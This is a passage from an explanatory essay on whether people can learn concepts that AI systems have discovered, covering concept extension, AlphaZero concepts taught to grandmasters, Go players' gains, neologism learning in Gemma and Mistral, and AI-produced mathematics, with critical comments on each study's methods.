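Some of those applications depend on what we care about. Suppose that surgery turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to its molecules. The dog seems healthy, but its body can't use ordinary food, so it starves. People who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules might have labelled thousands of dogs as healthy or unhealthy without settling this case. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would still be the same diamond for its owner's purposes. The argument is that a method that extended both concepts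 correctly would need information about what we value in dogs and diamonds, but we gave it only factual answers about easy cases. It seems mysterious where that information could have come from.

One reply is that the method only needs to answer clear questions. If a thief grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust in the vault, the reporter can label the case ambiguous, and the system can choose plans that leave the diamond unambiguously safe. Defenders of the argument answer that recognising when a concept no longer applies also requires knowing what people care about. The mirror-image dog supports them, since it looks clearly healthy to anyone who doesn't know the chemistry. But the reporter might be able to leave out such cases without understanding values in general, by answering only in cases where the answer follows securely from the examples. Those cases could still include the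 flawless fake in the vault.

Another weakness is the assumption that a suitable predictor always exists for the next round. This is a strong assumption if the later rounds include deeply confusing cases, so it may produce the surprising conclusion. Even if the easy set kept growing forever, the method might not eventually cover everything. If there are infinitely many possible cases, the easy set might start with 10% of them and add 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, without ever passing 20%.

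The argument therefore casts doubt on whether a method that has seen only a limited set of familiar cases could guarantee correct answers in every unfamiliar one, but it does not prove that automation is impossible. Even a proof that no method could guarantee this would leave room for methods that are usually right. People could also study a network's concepts for themselves and decide, as they learned more, how far to extend their own concepts.

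## Can people learn concepts that only a machine has?

People have to learn what a machine has learned before they can extend their own concepts to cover it. Chess and Go are good tests of whether they can, because programs play both games better than any person and can be used to measure whether a player's moves have improved.

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could still be read from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; earlier version 2023) looked for AlphaZero concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

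### Finding a concept in AlphaZero's search

Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game and settles on the one it rates best. Schut and colleagues compared its activations along this preferred line with its activations along lines it had rated lower. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction **v** in the activations, and that the preferred line often has more of the concept at every step. A program then looked for the simplest direction that fits:

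$$\min\lVert\mathbf v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf z_t^{+}\ \ge\ \mathbf v\cdot\mathbf z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the activation at step *t* of the preferred line, and **z**<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> is the activation at the same step of a worse line. ‖**v**‖<sub>1</sub> adds up the sizes of the numbers in **v**, so keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. In practice the gap between the two sides has to be above zero, because otherwise a **v** of all zeros would satisfy the inequality. If one neuron always had a higher value in the preferred line, for example, a direction that picked out only that neuron would satisfy it. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

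This produced a large number of candidates, many of them familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues kept a candidate only if another program could learn it. To test this, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the full version on some of those positions and tested it on the others. The weaker version improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

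The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to people. They searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and then gave each concept a novelty score:

$$\text{novelty}=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert\mathbf v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert\mathbf v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

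The **u**s are directions that summarise AlphaZero's activations, either on positions from grandmasters' games or on positions from its own games. The score is positive if *k* directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better than *k* directions from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

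The score depends on what people have played, which isn't quite the same as what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it, and the idea could still be scored as new.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

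| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle shows what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, which invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, which justified what looks like a waste of time. A few moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

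All four players improved, though the fourth hardly did. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the smallest standard error consistent with these counts is about 0.3. With only four puzzles per concept, one lucky guess raises a score by 25 percentage points.

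The bigger problem is that the human study had no comparison group. The researchers tested whether programs learned just as much from random positions in AlphaZero's games, but they ran no such test with people. The grandmasters might have improved because they got used to the puzzles or learned that the answer was usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think players this experienced look for strange moves anyway. They describe the study as a proof of concept. A larger study could show half the players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and see whether they improved as much as the others.

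Being able to solve the puzzles is also different from being able to say what the concept is. The researchers tried to describe the concept behind the queen sacrifice, roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims while improving one's own pieces, but they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common. The grandmasters may have learned the concept from examples, as Kuhn's historian learns an old scientific term. But the historian can then teach the term to others, and nobody tested whether the grandmasters could teach the concept.

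### What happened to Go players

The evidence from Go involves far more people, but none of it concerns a particular concept. After losing to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Professionals soon began studying with such programs.

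Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved after such programs appeared, and the improvement was associated with more moves that nobody had played before. Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have improved" the decisions, since other things also changed during those years.

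Later work makes the programs a more likely cause. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access improved. Bilalić and colleagues also cite a study by Choi and others, in which the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

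The players may have learned the programs' moves without learning the ideas behind them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points out that human moves have matched those of such a program far more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying. A copied move can be both better than the old one and new to human play, so neither improvement nor novelty is enough to show understanding. Copying is easiest in the opening, where the same positions recur. Someone who has only memorised an opening should not know how to continue when the opponent does something unexpected, so the positions that follow an unusual reply would be a better test of understanding.

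Chess gives a less encouraging result. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that neural-network programs had not yet significantly changed how well the best of them played. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". He may well be right, because style can change without the quality of the moves changing much. Chess players had been training with very strong programs of an older kind since the 1990s, so they probably had less to gain than Go players did.

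### The case for new words

Chess players can say "fork" or "pin" instead of describing the position each time, but they have no such word for the idea behind AlphaZero's queen sacrifice. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need new words to understand AI systems, because the existing vocabulary developed around human concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary language might do the same job as a new word for a machine's concept. But they ask us to imagine having no word for "house" and describing one whenever the subject came up. Conversation would be slow, and we couldn't make compounds such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". A good new word would likewise let people combine a machine's concept with concepts they already have.

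The word also has to be at a useful level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word like "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues think explanations of AI systems are often too detailed or too vague. A record of every calculation in a network is too detailed to reuse, while a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague for predicting its next move.

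Hewitt and colleagues also warn about confirmation bias. Researchers hope to find human concepts in networks, so they are quick to accept a familiar label. The paper suggests that if anyone had really found a model's concept of safety, companies would already be using it to train safer models. This argument isn't conclusive, because a company could have practical reasons not to use an accurate finding. But the warning fits much of the evidence from interpretability tools, where features with convincing labels also respond to things the labels don't mention, or fail to respond to things the labels should cover.

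A new name alone doesn't remove the bias, since anyone who reads "sentiment" with a subscript M will still think of ordinary sentiment first. Hewitt and colleagues accept that naming a concept is only a start, and that people can learn it only if it is close enough to what they already understand. This is why researchers taught AlphaZero's ideas to world champions rather than beginners.

### Adding a word to a language model

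Several of the same researchers have since tried teaching new words to language models. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), the researchers added one new token to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained only that token's embedding, the list of numbers the model starts from when it reads the token.

To teach a word for one-sentence answers, they took ordinary questions and added "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in place of "~". Each question came with an answer *y*<sup>+</sup> that was one sentence long and an answer *y*<sup>−</sup> of the kind the model would normally give. Training adjusted the new embedding to reduce

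$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(r^{+}-r^{-})\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta r^{+}\big),\qquad r^{\pm}=\log\frac{p(y^{\pm}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{\pm}\mid x)}$$

*x* is the question with the new word in it, *p* is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability it assigned before training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The first term falls as the one-sentence answer becomes more likely relative to the ordinary one. The second falls as the one-sentence answer becomes more likely than it was before training, so the model can't succeed just by making both answers unlikely.

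The researchers then asked the model what the new word meant. Nothing in the training had described its meaning, so the model might have made something up. To check, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's explanation and measured whether the answers changed in the same way, a test they call plug-in evaluation. The table shows how far each kind of prompt moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) towards that of the training answers (100%).

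| What the training answers had in common | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions did well, but the model had help producing them. It answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into a single instruction. If the small model's answers were wrong or flattering, the stronger model could have detected this regardless of what they said about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the word "like".

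### Synonyms that only machines recognise

Some of the one-word synonyms were strange. For the word that meant one-sentence answers, the model suggested "lack", among others. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma listed the main ingredients and told the user to repeat. The same phrase also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

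Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect a model's behaviour in a way that makes little sense to people. The effect also appears in Gemini, so the link between "lack" and brevity must already have existed in both models rather than coming from the new embedding. This may be because Google trained both. Still, a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that a short one was wanted. The researchers judged the word odd themselves, and it would be useful to know how other people respond to it.

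Some of the other odd synonyms may simply reflect the new words' starting points. Each new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding. The word that meant answers full of "like" started from "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These describe the starting word, and none of them had much effect on the answers. The word for flattery also started from "single", and its synonyms included "unique" and "unrivaled". Asking for an "unrivaled" answer did produce some flattery, so the starting word can't fully explain those synonyms.

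Plug-in evaluation tests whether an explanation works on a model, and "lack" passes that test even though it tells a human reader little. Natural-language autoencoders have the same problem, since a reconstructor can use text well even when that text would mislead a person. To find out whether people have learned what a new word means, we would have to give them the explanation and ask them to pick out answers that fit it.

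Nearly all the concepts in these experiments were human ones, such as brevity and flattery, so the results mainly show that people can teach words to machines. The closest thing to a machine's own concept was a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a given reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when asked with the new word, and 28% of the time when it had only a few examples in its prompt. The researchers didn't try to teach people to recognize such answers.

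A new word may add little when people can already describe the concept in plain English. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught the language model Mistral 7B a new word for answers of under 50 words. The word cut its average answer from 303 words to 53, but a plain English instruction cut it to 55. For answers suited to children, the plain instruction worked better than the new word. When they asked the model to explain that word, it sometimes invented others, such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect these were failed attempts to produce the new word, so an unfamiliar term from a machine may not stand for an unfamiliar concept.

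### Checking a proof and understanding it

Mathematics might be an easier place to learn new ideas from a machine, because a proof lays out the reasons for its conclusion, whereas AlphaZero can only show its moves. AI systems have recently produced a lot of mathematics to study. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and in October it released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with formally checked proofs. Anthropic and Google have reported advances too, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

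A formally checked proof is written in a language so precise that a computer can confirm every step. People still need to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, but they don't have to follow the argument to know that it is valid. Without a computer check, they usually have to follow it. When OpenAI shared its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. An expert who has to find out whether a proof works will normally learn something about why it works. A computer check removes the need for that review, and with hundreds of manuscripts, few experts may choose to study the proofs anyway.

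The order in which people and the model worked on the August results therefore matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model found the arguments, people then prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model formalised the arguments afterwards. So there was a version for people to read. Scientific American reports that experts spent days on the nearly 250-page paper and that many grew frustrated. They said two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent mathematical papers without properly citing them.

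A computer check would not have revealed the borrowing, because a borrowed idea is as valid as a new one. The experts had to understand the arguments well enough to recognise where they came from. Their complaint also suggests that, in those two cases at least, the model was using concepts people already had. Mathematicians were more impressed by the originality of the Erdős result. One, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". His colleague Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, was also impressed.

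A proof can be ingenious without introducing an alien concept, because it can combine familiar definitions in a new way. It would be a stronger sign that people had learned something if they used the idea on a different problem without the model's help. OpenAI says that the Erdős disproof has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. If people did the thinking in that work, they have taken a machine's idea beyond the kind of problem it came from, which the grandmasters were never asked to do.

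Researchers could test this more directly by giving some mathematicians a machine's proof, telling others only that the theorem is true, and then asking both groups to work on a related problem. If the first group did better, they would have learned something from the proof beyond the result.

People also need time to develop ideas, and the mathematician Terence Tao fears they may not get it. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it, before the original project has reached its full potential. Mathematicians then have a reason not to share promising directions. Tao thinks such secrecy would reverse centuries of open science and seriously damage the field in the long term.
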